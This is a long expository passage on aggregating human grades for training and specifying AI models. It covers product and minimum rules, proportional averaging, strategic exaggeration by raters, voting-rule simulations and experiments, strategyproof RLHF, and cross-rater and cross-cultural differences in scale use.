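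Comparing answers by the product of their grades or by their lowest grade protects people against a target they reject. Suppose four raters give one answer a 10 and another a 6, while a fifth rater gives the first a 0 and the second a 10. The first answer wins on totals, 40 to 34, but the second wins on products, 12,960 to 0, and on lowest grades, 6 to 0.

The same mechanism gives every rater a veto. R's two supporters grade R 10 and Q 9. If one of them gives Q a 0 instead, Q's product falls from 41,472 to 0 and R wins with 800. That rater gains one point, while three others each get an answer they graded 2 instead of one they graded 8. Honest zeros are also a problem when there are many raters. If each of 1,000 raters has an independent 1% chance of giving an answer a 0, only about one answer in 23,000 avoids a zero, and all the others tie at 0.

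A product also needs a meaningful zero. Balinski and Laraki point out that multiplication makes sense for lengths or temperatures in kelvin, but not for temperatures in Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary. If every grade in the chatbot case goes up by 10, P's product becomes 800,000 and R's becomes 691,200, so P overtakes R. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. A developer would need a similar baseline, such as a rule that 0 means "no better than having no chatbot".

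The lowest-grade rule instead needs grade levels to be comparable across raters. If one rater never gives more than a 3 and nobody else gives less than a 3, that rater's grades are always the lowest, so their favourite wins whatever the others want.

*GTAlign* (2025) treats averages, products and lowest grades as members of one family, in which a single parameter sets how easily one party's gain can offset another's loss. It trains a model on the square root of the product of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's, so the result is zero if either score is zero.

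Averaging grades within groups and then multiplying the group averages weakens individual vetoes. Anthropic has used a group-based consensus measure for public input. In the chatbot case, P's three supporters could form one group and R's two supporters the other. Q's group averages are 8 and 9, so its product is 72, against 20 for R and 0 for P. If one of R's supporters now gives Q a 0, Q still wins with 8 × 4.5 = 36. But every group has equal weight whatever its size, so the result depends heavily on who draws the group boundaries.

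MaxMin-RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, applies the lowest-grade idea to groups. It fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the AI to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. This works only if the developer knows what that group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that a minority group got worse responses as its share of the data shrank, and that it needed about 20% of the data to come near parity with the majority.

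A developer could also keep choosing by total grade but exclude any target that harms a person or group by more than a set amount. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods of this kind and show that protecting the worst-off person as much as possible is a special case. They measure each person's welfare across all the choices a deployed model will face and set zero at the welfare that person would get if the model chose at random, so the zero is no longer arbitrary.

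### Fairness over many decisions

A value specification governs thousands of decisions, and a rule that seems fair on each one can leave a minority with nothing overall. Suppose a chatbot faces 1,000 prompts, and on every one the same 60 raters grade a short answer 10 and a long answer 0, while the other 40 do the reverse. Choosing the short answer is reasonable for any single prompt, but if the developer chooses it every time, the 40 never get the answer they prefer.

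The developer could instead add up each rater's grades over all 1,000 prompts and then combine those sums across raters. Adding the sums still gives the majority every prompt. Multiplying them gives the majority 600 prompts and the minority 400, in proportion to their numbers. Maximising the lowest sum gives each side 500. To produce either split, the model has to answer similar prompts differently. Halpern and colleagues mention that a developer could do this by training several versions of a model for different groups and picking one at random each time.

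Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, ask whether one fixed formula can share influence in this way. In their setting, each rater has a *scoring vector*, a list of weights on features such as an answer's length or its number of caveats. The rater's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. The usual way to combine raters is to average their vectors, which ranks answers exactly as averaging their scores would. This is therefore score voting in a reusable form, except that Baharav and colleagues give every vector the same length, which removes differences in how strongly raters feel.

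They call a formula proportional if any group of raters who share a vector agrees with the formula's order on at least the group's share of pairs in the long run. If the group makes up 40% of the population, for example, it must agree on at least 40% of pairs of answers. The ordinary average can fail this test completely. In the example above, 60% of raters put a weight of −1 on length and 40% put +1, so the average is −0.2, which orders every pair the way the majority wants.

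Their main theorem is that a different kind of average, the *angular mean*, passes. The angular mean is the vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the raters' vectors. The theorem assumes that answers are spread evenly in every direction of the feature space, so two vectors d degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − d/180 of pairs. The angular mean therefore passes if it is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from a vector held by a fraction α of raters. If it were further away, some point on the great circle through both vectors, on the other side of the raters' vector, would have a smaller sum of squared angles.

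With a 60–40 split between opposites, the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's vector and 108 degrees from the minority's, so the majority agrees with it on 60% of pairs and the minority on 40%. But it puts about three times as much weight on a second feature that neither group cares about, such as caveats, as it does on length. The minority gets its share because this feature settles many of the comparisons, much as a weighted coin would.

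Ordinary averaging serves the minority much better when the groups care about different things. If the 60% cared only about length and the 40% only about caveats, the average would agree with the minority on about 69% of pairs, under the same assumption about how answers are spread.

Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed scoring vector can guarantee everyone a proportional share within each small batch of answers, though the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow. They tested several rules on people's judgements about self-driving car dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donation. On the full data, people's vectors were fairly similar, and the ordinary average did about as well as the angular mean.

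The ordinary average and the angular mean diverged when the researchers kept only the pair of features on which people disagreed most. In the kidney data, the worst-served of 404 participants got 0.3 times a proportional share under the ordinary average and 3.3 times under the angular mean. But a proportional share for one person in 404 is only about 0.25%, so even the angular mean matched its worst-served participant on less than 1% of pairs. The theorem's guarantee is much stronger for a large bloc with identical views than for a loose minority whose members each hold a slightly different vector. A rule that ranks each batch separately, and reduces people's weight as they get their way, matched its worst-served participant on about 19% of pairs.

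## Simulations and election experiments: what happens when raters exaggerate

The proofs about score voting take the ballots as given, but raters who know how the developer will use their grades may not report them honestly. In a new example, five raters have mild preferences between two answers, S and T. The two who prefer T can make it win instead of S by exaggerating their grades.

| | Honest grades | Only T's supporters exaggerate | Everyone exaggerates |
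|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | S 7, T 5 | S 7, T 5 | S 10, T 0 |
| Each of two raters | S 6, T 7 | S 0, T 10 | S 0, T 10 |
| Totals | S 33, T 29 | S 21, T 35 | S 30, T 20 |

Either of T's supporters could have done this alone, since one exaggerated ballot puts T ahead by 32 to 27. If all five voters exaggerate, S wins again, because score voting between two options then becomes a majority vote. In this example, exaggeration does harm only when one side exaggerates more than the other.

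### Why another rule won't remove the incentive

With only two options, a developer can avoid the problem by holding a majority vote, in which nobody can do better than vote for the option they prefer. There is no such solution for three or more options. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three options to win, and has no dictator, someone's best ballot must sometimes depend on what the others do. Mark Satterthwaite published a closely related result for rankings in 1975. Gibbard's theorem covers any kind of ballot, so it applies to grades even though Arrow's theorem does not.

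In the chatbot case, the best ballot depends on which two options are in contention. A rater who grades P at 10, Q at 8 and R at 2 should lower Q to 0 if the contest is between P and Q, but raise it to 10 if the contest is between Q and R.

In 1978 Gibbard extended his analysis to rules that use chance. The only such rules under which nobody can ever gain by ranking dishonestly are those that pick at random among procedures that each follow one person's ballot or consider only two options. For example, a developer could draw one rater at random and adopt their favourite, or draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

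Both lotteries do badly on the chatbot ballots, where Q has the highest total, 42 points, but is nobody's favourite. Drawing a rater gives P a 60% chance and R a 40% chance, so it never selects Q, and the expected total is 28.4 points. Drawing a pair selects P two thirds of the time and Q one third, for an expected total of 34 points.

### The best ballot in a large election

Suppose a voter values P at 10, Q at 7 and R at 0, and has decided to give P the top grade and R the bottom one. The grade for Q matters only if Q is nearly tied for first place. Raising it can gain the voter 7 points if Q is nearly tied with R, or lose them 3 if Q is nearly tied with P.

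In a large election, the chance of tipping a near-tie rises roughly in proportion to the points a voter adds. Each extra point for Q is therefore worth about the same amount, which is proportional to

7 × (chance of a Q–R tie) − 3 × (chance of a P–Q tie)

If this is positive, the voter should give Q a 10, and if it is negative, a 0. A grade in between is as good as a 0 or 10 only if the two terms cancel out.

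Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier prove a general version of this result in *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014). They call a ballot extremal if it isn't equivalent to abstaining and no mixture of other ballots reproduces it. Two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. Approval voting and a 0-to-10 scale meet this condition, so the nine grades in the middle make no difference if voters are strategic.

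The result doesn't hold for small electorates. Suppose our voter faces three others and thinks two situations are equally likely:

| | Others' total for P | Others' total for Q | Others' total for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| Second situation | 5 | 20 | 24 |

If the voter gives P a 10 and R a 0, giving Q a 5 makes P win in the first situation and Q win in the second, which is the best the voter can do. Giving Q a 0 would let R win in the second situation, and giving Q a 10 would make Q beat P in the first. Even so, *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, finds that adding grades doesn't significantly change which options can win in a small electorate.

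Exaggeration also preserves much of a voter's order of preference. In simulations, Smith found that strategic score voters with random preferences never reversed the order of two candidates in three-candidate races. They did so on about one ballot in 36 with four candidates, and about one in 15 with five. Strategic ballots mostly leave out how strong the preferences are.

In 2009, Laslier modelled strategic approval voting in a very large electorate whose members care only about who wins, know from polls which candidates are ahead, and face a small chance that any vote will be misrecorded. In this model, a voter should approve every candidate they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the runner-up.

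If the polls are right, the winner must then be a Condorcet winner. The winner's score is the number of voters who prefer them to the runner-up, and every other candidate's score is the number who prefer that candidate to the winner. Since the winner outscores the runner-up, a majority prefers the winner to the runner-up. No other candidate scores higher than the runner-up, so the winner beats the rest head to head as well.

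In the chatbot case, P's three supporters would give P a 10 and Q and R a 0, while R's two supporters would give both Q and R a 10. P would win with 30 points to 20 each for Q and R. A developer who chose score voting to take account of strong feelings would get the result of a majority vote instead.

These assumptions don't fit a typical panel of paid raters. The panel for any one answer is small, nobody publishes a poll, and raters are usually paid for their time and may never learn which answer won. A rater who sees only two of the answers can't tell which others are close rivals. Their main temptation is probably to rush. A public consultation fits the assumptions much better, especially if thousands of people can join, campaign groups can recruit them, and the organisers show running totals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes a stronger view, treating raters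 as strategic once they understand how the developer will combine their judgements.

### Simulated elections

Simulations can estimate how much exaggeration matters on average. Smith's 2000 study is the best known that includes score voting. He measured *Bayesian regret*, the average difference between the best candidate's total utility and the winner's.

Smith's program generated the voters' utilities in two main ways. In the simpler one, each voter's utility for each candidate was an independent random number. In the other, voters and candidates had random positions on up to four issues, and a voter's utility for a candidate depended on how well their positions matched, plus some noise. He tried 144 combinations of settings, with 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates, and ran at least 666,666 elections for each.

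Honest score voters in the simulation stretched their utilities to fill the scale, so they were relative graders. Strategic voters used only the top and bottom grades, depending on which candidates led the polls. The table shows results for 50 voters, five candidates and two issues. It converts regret into a percentage, where 0% means the result is as good as a random winner and 100% means the best candidate always wins. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* presents Smith's results in the same way.

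| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 95% | 77% |
| Borda | 90% | 52% |
| A Condorcet rule | 85% | 41% |
| Approval voting | 84% | 77% |
| Instant runoff | 76% | 39% |
| Plurality | 62% | 39% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 39% | Honesty is best |
| Favourite of a random voter | 14% | Honesty is best |

Score voting had the lowest regret of the 31 systems in all 144 settings, whether voters were honest or strategic. The last two rows show the lotteries that reward honesty. Both had much higher regret than score voting with everyone exaggerating, so by this measure preventing exaggeration does more harm than allowing it.

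Smith's measure of success favours score voting from the start, though. Electing the candidate with the highest total of honest utilities gives zero regret by definition, and score voting does almost the same thing. Smith complained that earlier researchers had judged rules by how often they elect the Condorcet winner, a measure "intentionally contrived" to make Condorcet's system look best. But someone who believes in majority rule could make the same complaint about regret. Even with only two candidates, the two measures disagreed in about 10% of the simulated elections, because the majority's choice had the lower total utility.

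The figures for strategic voters also depend on an odd assumption about polls. In Smith's program, the first two candidates on the list were always the frontrunners, regardless of how much voters liked them. Under most of the ranking rules, strategic voters put one frontrunner first and the other last, so one of the two nearly always won. The election was in effect a majority vote between two random candidates, which explains why instant runoff, plurality and the random pair all score 39%. Score voters could also give a top grade to a better third candidate. Real polls usually identify candidates with substantial support, so these figures probably exaggerate the advantage of score voting.

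In *What makes a single-winner election method good?*, a contributor to an election-methods mailing list similarly described Smith's strategies as simple rules of thumb "justified by some handwaving".

The advantage of score voting also shrinks when voters don't know their own interests well. Smith added random errors to the utilities that voters acted on but calculated regret from the true ones. With 200 voters, five candidates and large errors, honest score voting fell to 26% and honest plurality to 19%. Score voting still came first, but the choice of rule mattered much less than the quality of the judgements.

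Simulations in which everyone is equally strategic don't capture the danger in the example with S and T, where only one side exaggerated. In *STAR voting*, Smith says that his earlier program in effect chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether each voter would be honest, which spreads strategic voters evenly among the candidates' supporters. He credits the statistician Jameson Quinn with pointing out that a runoff might help when only one side is strategic. According to *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)*, score voting still had less regret than instant runoff and Condorcet rules in simulations designed to make lopsided exaggeration severe. That result is reassuring about averages, but the honest side can still lose a particular vote because the other side exaggerated.

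Quinn later worked on *voter satisfaction efficiency*, the same percentage as in the table, with more realistic voters. In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) simulated 10,000 electorates with six candidates each. The voters form clusters that share views on some groups of issues but not others. Before each election, the program polls these voters with a typical error of 5 points, so the frontrunners are candidates whom voters actually like.

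With these polls, voting strategically based on who could win raised voter satisfaction under every rule where it benefited the strategic voters themselves. In Smith's results, by contrast, every system had less regret when voters were honest, according to a passage from William Poundstone's book quoted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*. The difference probably comes at least partly from the polls, since a voter who concentrates on two strong candidates does less damage than one who concentrates on two arbitrary ones.

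Wolk and colleagues also measured the incentive for one-sided strategy. Their program takes a faction that could benefit and changes its members' ballots one at a time until the winner changes. It then records how much the last voter to switch gained or lost. A score of 100% would mean that the tactic always replaces an average candidate with that voter's favourite. The most rewarding tactic scored 14% under plurality, 10% under approval voting and 2% under STAR, which adds a runoff between the two candidates with the highest totals. A leading Condorcet rule gave voters no incentive to use any of the tactics they tried.

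The study didn't test plain score voting. Strategic score voters grade much like approval voters, so score voting's figure may be closer to 10% than to 2%. STAR and the Condorcet rule also had the highest voter satisfaction. The lead author directs an organisation that campaigns for some of these rules, including STAR, although Quinn says he had hoped his early simulations would support rules like majority judgment.

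### Experiments at French polling stations

Simulated voters follow whatever strategy the programmer gives them. To see what real voters do, researchers have run trials alongside French presidential elections. *Which result for which voting rule?* (Baujard, Igersheim and Laslier, 2010) analyses trials of approval voting and a 0-to-2 scale from the 2002 and 2007 elections. Researchers ran more experiments in 2012, 2017 and 2022.

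*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2012 experiment. On the day of the first round, the researchers invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to fill in experimental ballots, and 2,340 agreed. Everyone used approval voting and one other scale, which was 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. A blank counted as zero. Conservative voters were less willing to take part, so the researchers weighted the ballots to match the official national result.

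The table gives the rank of the top six candidates in the official vote under each rule.

| | Official first round | Approval | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

François Hollande won under every rule, but the order behind him changed a lot. François Bayrou, a centrist, rose from fifth to second on all three grading scales, while Marine Le Pen of the far right fell from third to fifth or lower. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2013), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, call candidates like Le Pen and Nicolas Sarkozy "exclusive", because they arouse strong feelings, and candidates like Bayrou "inclusive", because support for them is broad. They say grading helps inclusive candidates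 because voters can support several people at once, and because the official two-round system encourages its own kind of strategic voting.

If voters had followed the large-election theory, they would have used only the highest and lowest grades, but many did not. In Saint-Étienne, about 53% of voters approved of at least one candidate to whom they had given the middle grade on the 0-to-2 scale, so at least that share of the ballots analysed used the middle grade. The researchers also cite their other work, which suggests that strategic behaviour may not be a central issue when people grade candidates in political elections.

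This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The experimenters asked people to treat the ballots as real, but the grades couldn't affect who became president, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The participants were volunteers, and no party told its supporters how to grade.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about negative grades. In theory, a scale of −1, 0 and 1 works exactly like one of 0, 1 and 2. But even after the researchers added 1 to every grade in Louvigny, which used the first scale, the average there was 0.82, against 0.56 in Saint-Étienne, which used the second. Part of the gap arose because a blank counted as the middle grade in Louvigny and the lowest in Saint-Étienne, which helped little-known candidates in Louvigny.

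The share of top grades also rose for some candidates, which blanks can't explain. It more than doubled for Eva Joly, the Green candidate, and was about seven times as high for Jacques Cheminade, who came last. On the scale from −1 to 1, only the top grade is positive, so a voter who wanted to show any support had to use it. Voters also seemed reluctant to give −1 to candidates they didn't strongly reject. They weren't reluctant to give it to Le Pen or Sarkozy, whose grades hardly changed, and Le Pen fell behind three minor candidates.

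A developer who codes a thumbs-down as −1, no opinion as 0 and a thumbs-up as 1 could see similar effects. Suppose there are 100 raters and skipped answers also count as 0. An answer that two raters disliked and the rest skipped scores −2, which beats the −5 for an answer that 45 liked and 50 disliked.

### When one ballot hardly matters

The theory of large elections describes the best ballot for someone who cares only about the result. But the more voters there are, the less anyone gains by casting that ballot. Smith calculates that if a million people vote by tossing fair coins, one more vote has about a 1 in 1,671 chance of affecting the result. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing the leading candidate, the chance that one more vote matters falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

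With stakes this low, even a slight wish to do the right thing can outweigh self-interest. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni developed this argument in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009). They assume that people get some satisfaction from voting for what they consider ethical, whether or not their vote changes anything. As the chance of deciding the result falls, this satisfaction counts for more, and those who feel it strongly make up a growing share of voters. In their laboratory experiments, participants voted less selfishly when their votes were less likely to be decisive, as predicted.

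Their experiments concern selfish voting rather than exaggerated grades, and a rater can exaggerate without being selfish. A rater who thinks a chatbot's answer is dangerous may feel a moral duty to give it a 0, even if an honest grade would be 3. Still, if most people mildly prefer to tell the truth, a developer has less reason to worry about exaggeration in a pool of thousands than in a panel of five. A small chance of a random check could strengthen that preference in a large pool, if the developer designs the check so that a checked rater who misreported gets a worse result.

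### Raters who steer a model

In model training, a rater can influence far more than one answer because the reward model extends each judgement to new requests. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport to change the final model. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. The raters compare pairs of responses, and each rater's true score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features.

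Their simplest example works just like exaggeration in score voting. We can call the two features directness and caution. The first rater cares only about directness and the second only about caution. Response A scores ½ on both, while response B scores ¾ on directness and 0 on caution. Adding the raters' scores gives A 1 point and B ¾, so A wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like directness, their score for A falls from ½ to 0. B then wins by ¾ to ½, and the first rater gets a response they truly value at ¾ instead of ½.

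One strategic rater can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single rater can make the final model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This claim gives the rater control over choices that involve the feature.

They also prove that, with k raters, every strategyproof method has cases where it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, however much data the developer collects. They prove this by turning each training problem into an election and applying Gibbard's result. A strategyproof method must either follow one rater, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless. The bound describes the worst case, so a strategyproof method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

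To avoid this cost, they propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, given the limited data.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every plausible combination.
4. Judge each possible model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best.

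The median limits what an exaggerating rater can do, as it does with grades. The amount a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they label, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. The method's shortfall from the best model has two parts, which grow roughly as √(d/k) and k√(d/n) for d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must label about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, or about eight times as many in total.

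The guarantee also assumes that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This isn't true in the example with A and B, where more directness means less caution. When it is true and data are plentiful, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Suppose 60% of raters give warnings a weight of −1 and 40% give them +10. The average weight is 3.4, but the median is −1, so the model would leave warnings out. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the shortfall disappears with enough raters and data, but their proof relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen here.

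Wojtowicz and colleagues also arrive at majority votes, by a different argument. They show that a strategyproof method must in effect give each rater a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on the other raters' reports, then pick that rater's favourite from it. One such method reduces each rater's judgement on every question to a choice between two responses and takes a majority vote on each question. Exaggerating can't help, because the votes don't record how strongly anyone feels. Gibbard's obstacle doesn't arise either, because each vote has only two options and a rater's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question.

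They also consider drawing a rater at random and following that person's preferences. This doesn't require training a separate model for each rater, because one model that varies its responses can give everyone the same expected welfare as the draw. But both methods discard the strength of people's preferences, and measuring that strength is the main reason for collecting grades.

Payments might let a developer keep that information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several schemes that reward truthful reports even when nobody can check them against a correct answer. The simplest scheme pays raters when their answers match someone else's, which works for questions with a shared answer. On a political question where raters really disagree, it would pay the minority to report the majority's opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often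 impractical.

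## Studies of how people use rating scales

Even if nobody exaggerates, adding grades makes sense only if a point means about as much from one rater as from another and a grade doesn't depend on what else the rater saw. Survey researchers have worried about the first condition for decades, mostly in studies of happiness and personality. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2025 working paper on survey scales, still lists as one of the main reasons for scepticism that "6 out of 10" may not mean the same thing to two people.

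### Separating habit from opinion

If one rater gives an answer 9 and another gives it 6, the first may like it more or may just be generous. To tell these apart, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 Americans 18 *calibration questions* about things that should look the same to everyone. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was, and how good some briefly described situations were.

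Each person's ratings were close to a straight-line function of the average person's, so two numbers describe how a person uses the scale. The *shifter* is how many points higher or lower than average the person rates things, and the *stretcher* is how far apart they put things that the average person puts one point apart. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of people had a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6. When the researchers tested people again about seven weeks later, roughly half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted.

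Shifters cancel out on complete ballots, but stretchers work like voting weights. Someone with a stretcher of 1.6 has four times as much influence as someone with 0.4. Here is a more extreme case, in which two groups of ten raters have exactly opposite opinions:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten raters who use the whole scale | 10 | 0 |
| Each of ten raters who stay between 4 and 7 | 4 | 7 |
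| Total | 140 | 70 |

A gets twice as many points as B, and it would take 34 cautious raters to outvote the ten bold ones. If both groups used the whole scale, A and B would tie at 100.

When raters don't all grade the same answers, those who grade everything higher or lower than others do can also affect the result. If three raters grade one answer and three others grade an equally good one, differences in leniency alone would typically put the two averages about 6 points apart on a 100-point scale.

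These habits matter less if they are unrelated to people's opinions, as Pivato's result about large populations suggests. Benjamin and colleagues show that a plain average is off by the covariance between people's stretchers and their true levels. Demographic variables such as age, income and education explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, which is fairly reassuring for a developer who worries that one demographic group will outweigh another. But people who use the whole scale could still want different things from a chatbot than people who don't, and demographic data wouldn't reveal it.

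Some people don't convert their opinions into grades linearly. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many respondents to life-satisfaction questions use only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10, and that education predicts who does this. If such a rater thinks one answer deserves a 7 and another an 8, they may give 5 and 10, which turns a one-point preference into a five-point one.

### Differences between countries

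Researchers call habits like these *response styles*. The main ones are favouring the ends of the scale (extreme responding), favouring the middle, and agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises her study of 26 countries, in which Japanese respondents used the middle of the scale most and agreed least. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also avoided the extremes, while those in Malaysia and India favoured them.

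These patterns could reflect real differences in opinion. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) reduced that problem by having 2,965 students rate the same 30 fictional people, each described in a sentence or two, on traits such as orderliness and self-discipline. Differences between the 22 samples accounted for 8.2% of the variation in extreme responding, so most of it was between people in the same sample.

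The Hong Kong sample had the least extreme responding and the Changchun sample had the most, though both are Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with Harzing's finding that people in China and Hong Kong respond alike. Differences in translation may explain part of the gap, but a rater's country seems a poor guide to how they use a scale.

Even so, response styles can change how countries compare, because a style shared within a country doesn't average out the way individual differences do. When Mõttus and colleagues corrected the students' ratings of their own conscientiousness for response style, individual scores barely changed (the corrected and original scores correlated at 0.98). But Hong Kong rose 11 places in the ranking of samples and Germany rose 8, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7. The correction may have gone too far, because it also removes any real differences that go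 along with extreme responding.

In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed a study of 45 countries that had found that reported experiences of love first rise with economic development and then fall. After they corrected for extreme responding, the estimated curve was about half as strong and no longer clearly different from zero. They recommend trying several corrections, since it isn't obvious which is best.

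A developer should be more careful when comparing how much two countries like a behaviour than when comparing how much the pooled raters like two behaviours. If a country's raters are all lenient, they raise the grades of both behaviours.

### What graded AI datasets add

The best-known graded dataset of this kind is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the rater.

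Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings like those in PRISM are less comparable between people than rankings are. PRISM had no calibration questions, and people wrote their own messages, so a low average could mean that a rater was harsh, asked hard questions, or happened to get weak models. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues mainly used head-to-head comparisons within each person's ratings, which avoids this problem but ignores most of the information about strength of preference. They also used average ratings to estimate how well a chosen model would serve different groups.

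Differences between raters are easier to see in datasets where many people grade the same material. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts graded AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. The most lenient rater averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64, a gap of 1.25 standard deviations, which is large by the usual statistical standards. The gap was 1.69 points on whether the AI set proper boundaries. If one rater were simply harsher, the gap would be about the same on every criterion, so the two probably also disagreed about what makes a response good.

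*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests this more directly, though with emotional scenarios instead of AI responses. Each participant rated 30 scenarios, and the researchers checked whether a person's way of judging one random half carried over to the other. It did, with a correlation of 0.66 after removing each person's average rating and 0.69 after also removing the spread of each person's ratings. So the raters differed in more than how they used the scale.

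High agreement within a country doesn't show that different countries use a rating scale the same way. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, three people from the same place rate each response, including its severity from 1 to 5. Agreement in Bangladesh and Singapore was between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated agreement separately for each place, so raters in two places could each have perfect agreement even if one group gave a 4 to the same severity that the other gave a 2.

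Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose a way to check whether a group of raters uses safety grades consistently. They compare the group's grades with a reference, either the verdicts of trained raters or the grades of the rest of the crowd. A group does well if the responses it grades as more harmful are more likely to be unsafe by the reference, and if its grades separate safe responses from unsafe ones. They avoid assuming that raters' scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, because earlier research found that people often violate that assumption. Their check can show that a group's 4 is more harmful than its 3, but not that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size for two groups, which adding grades requires.

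### Grades that depend on what else is shown

The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, describes how the set of things people see affects their ratings. It grew out of ratings of simple things, such as the size of a box. According to the theory, a rating depends partly on where an item falls between the lowest and highest items, and partly on how many items fall below it. For n items and a scale from 0 to 10, we can write it as

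grade = 10 × [w × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (number of items below x)/(n − 1)]

where x is the rater's underlying opinion of the item and w is the weight on the first part. If w is 1, this is relative grading. If w is 0, it is the Borda rule on a different scale. Anything in between partly brings back Borda's problem with duplicates, even though the developer is adding up grades. Here is an example with w at one half, in which the developer adds three copies of B that everyone considers very slightly worse than B:

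| | Only A and B | Three near-copies of B added |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | A 10, B 0 | A 10, B 3.75 |
| Each of two raters | A 0, B 10 | A 0, B 10 |
| Totals | A 30, B 20 | A 30, B 31.25 |

The first three raters still think B is much worse than A, but B now looks better to them because three other answers are below it.

Whether people grade AI responses this way is less clear, but PRISM offers some indirect evidence. After the opening message, raters compared two responses from the same model. These tended to be more alike than responses from different models, and raters gave them closer grades. A purely relative grader would have rated one "Terrible" and the other "Perfect" however similar they were. So PRISM's raters graded at least partly on an absolute scale, though they may still have spread their grades somewhat to fit the set of responses they saw.

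PRISM could support a better test because it assigned the models at random. If people give the same model lower grades when it appears next to strong models than next to weak ones, the difference measures how much the other models shown affect its grades.

Raters could also judge by their community's standards instead of by comparison with the other options they are rating. Someone surrounded by very organised people might rate an ordinary person as disorganised. Mõttus and colleagues found only modest support for this idea in an earlier analysis of their 30 fictional people.

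The order of questions also matters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), some raters checked AI outputs for a list of specific errors and gave an overall score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. A developer who asks about safety just before asking for an overall grade may therefore unintentionally give safety more weight in the total.

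### How many steps a scale should have

A longer scale lets raters express finer distinctions, but it doesn't remove response styles. Harzing and colleagues found that going from five points to seven reduced extreme and middle responding but didn't eliminate the differences between countries, and had very little effect on the tendency to agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and language models graded the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and the models agreed most with people on the 0 to 5 scale. That matters if a model will stand in for human raters, but it doesn't show which scale best records people's opinions.

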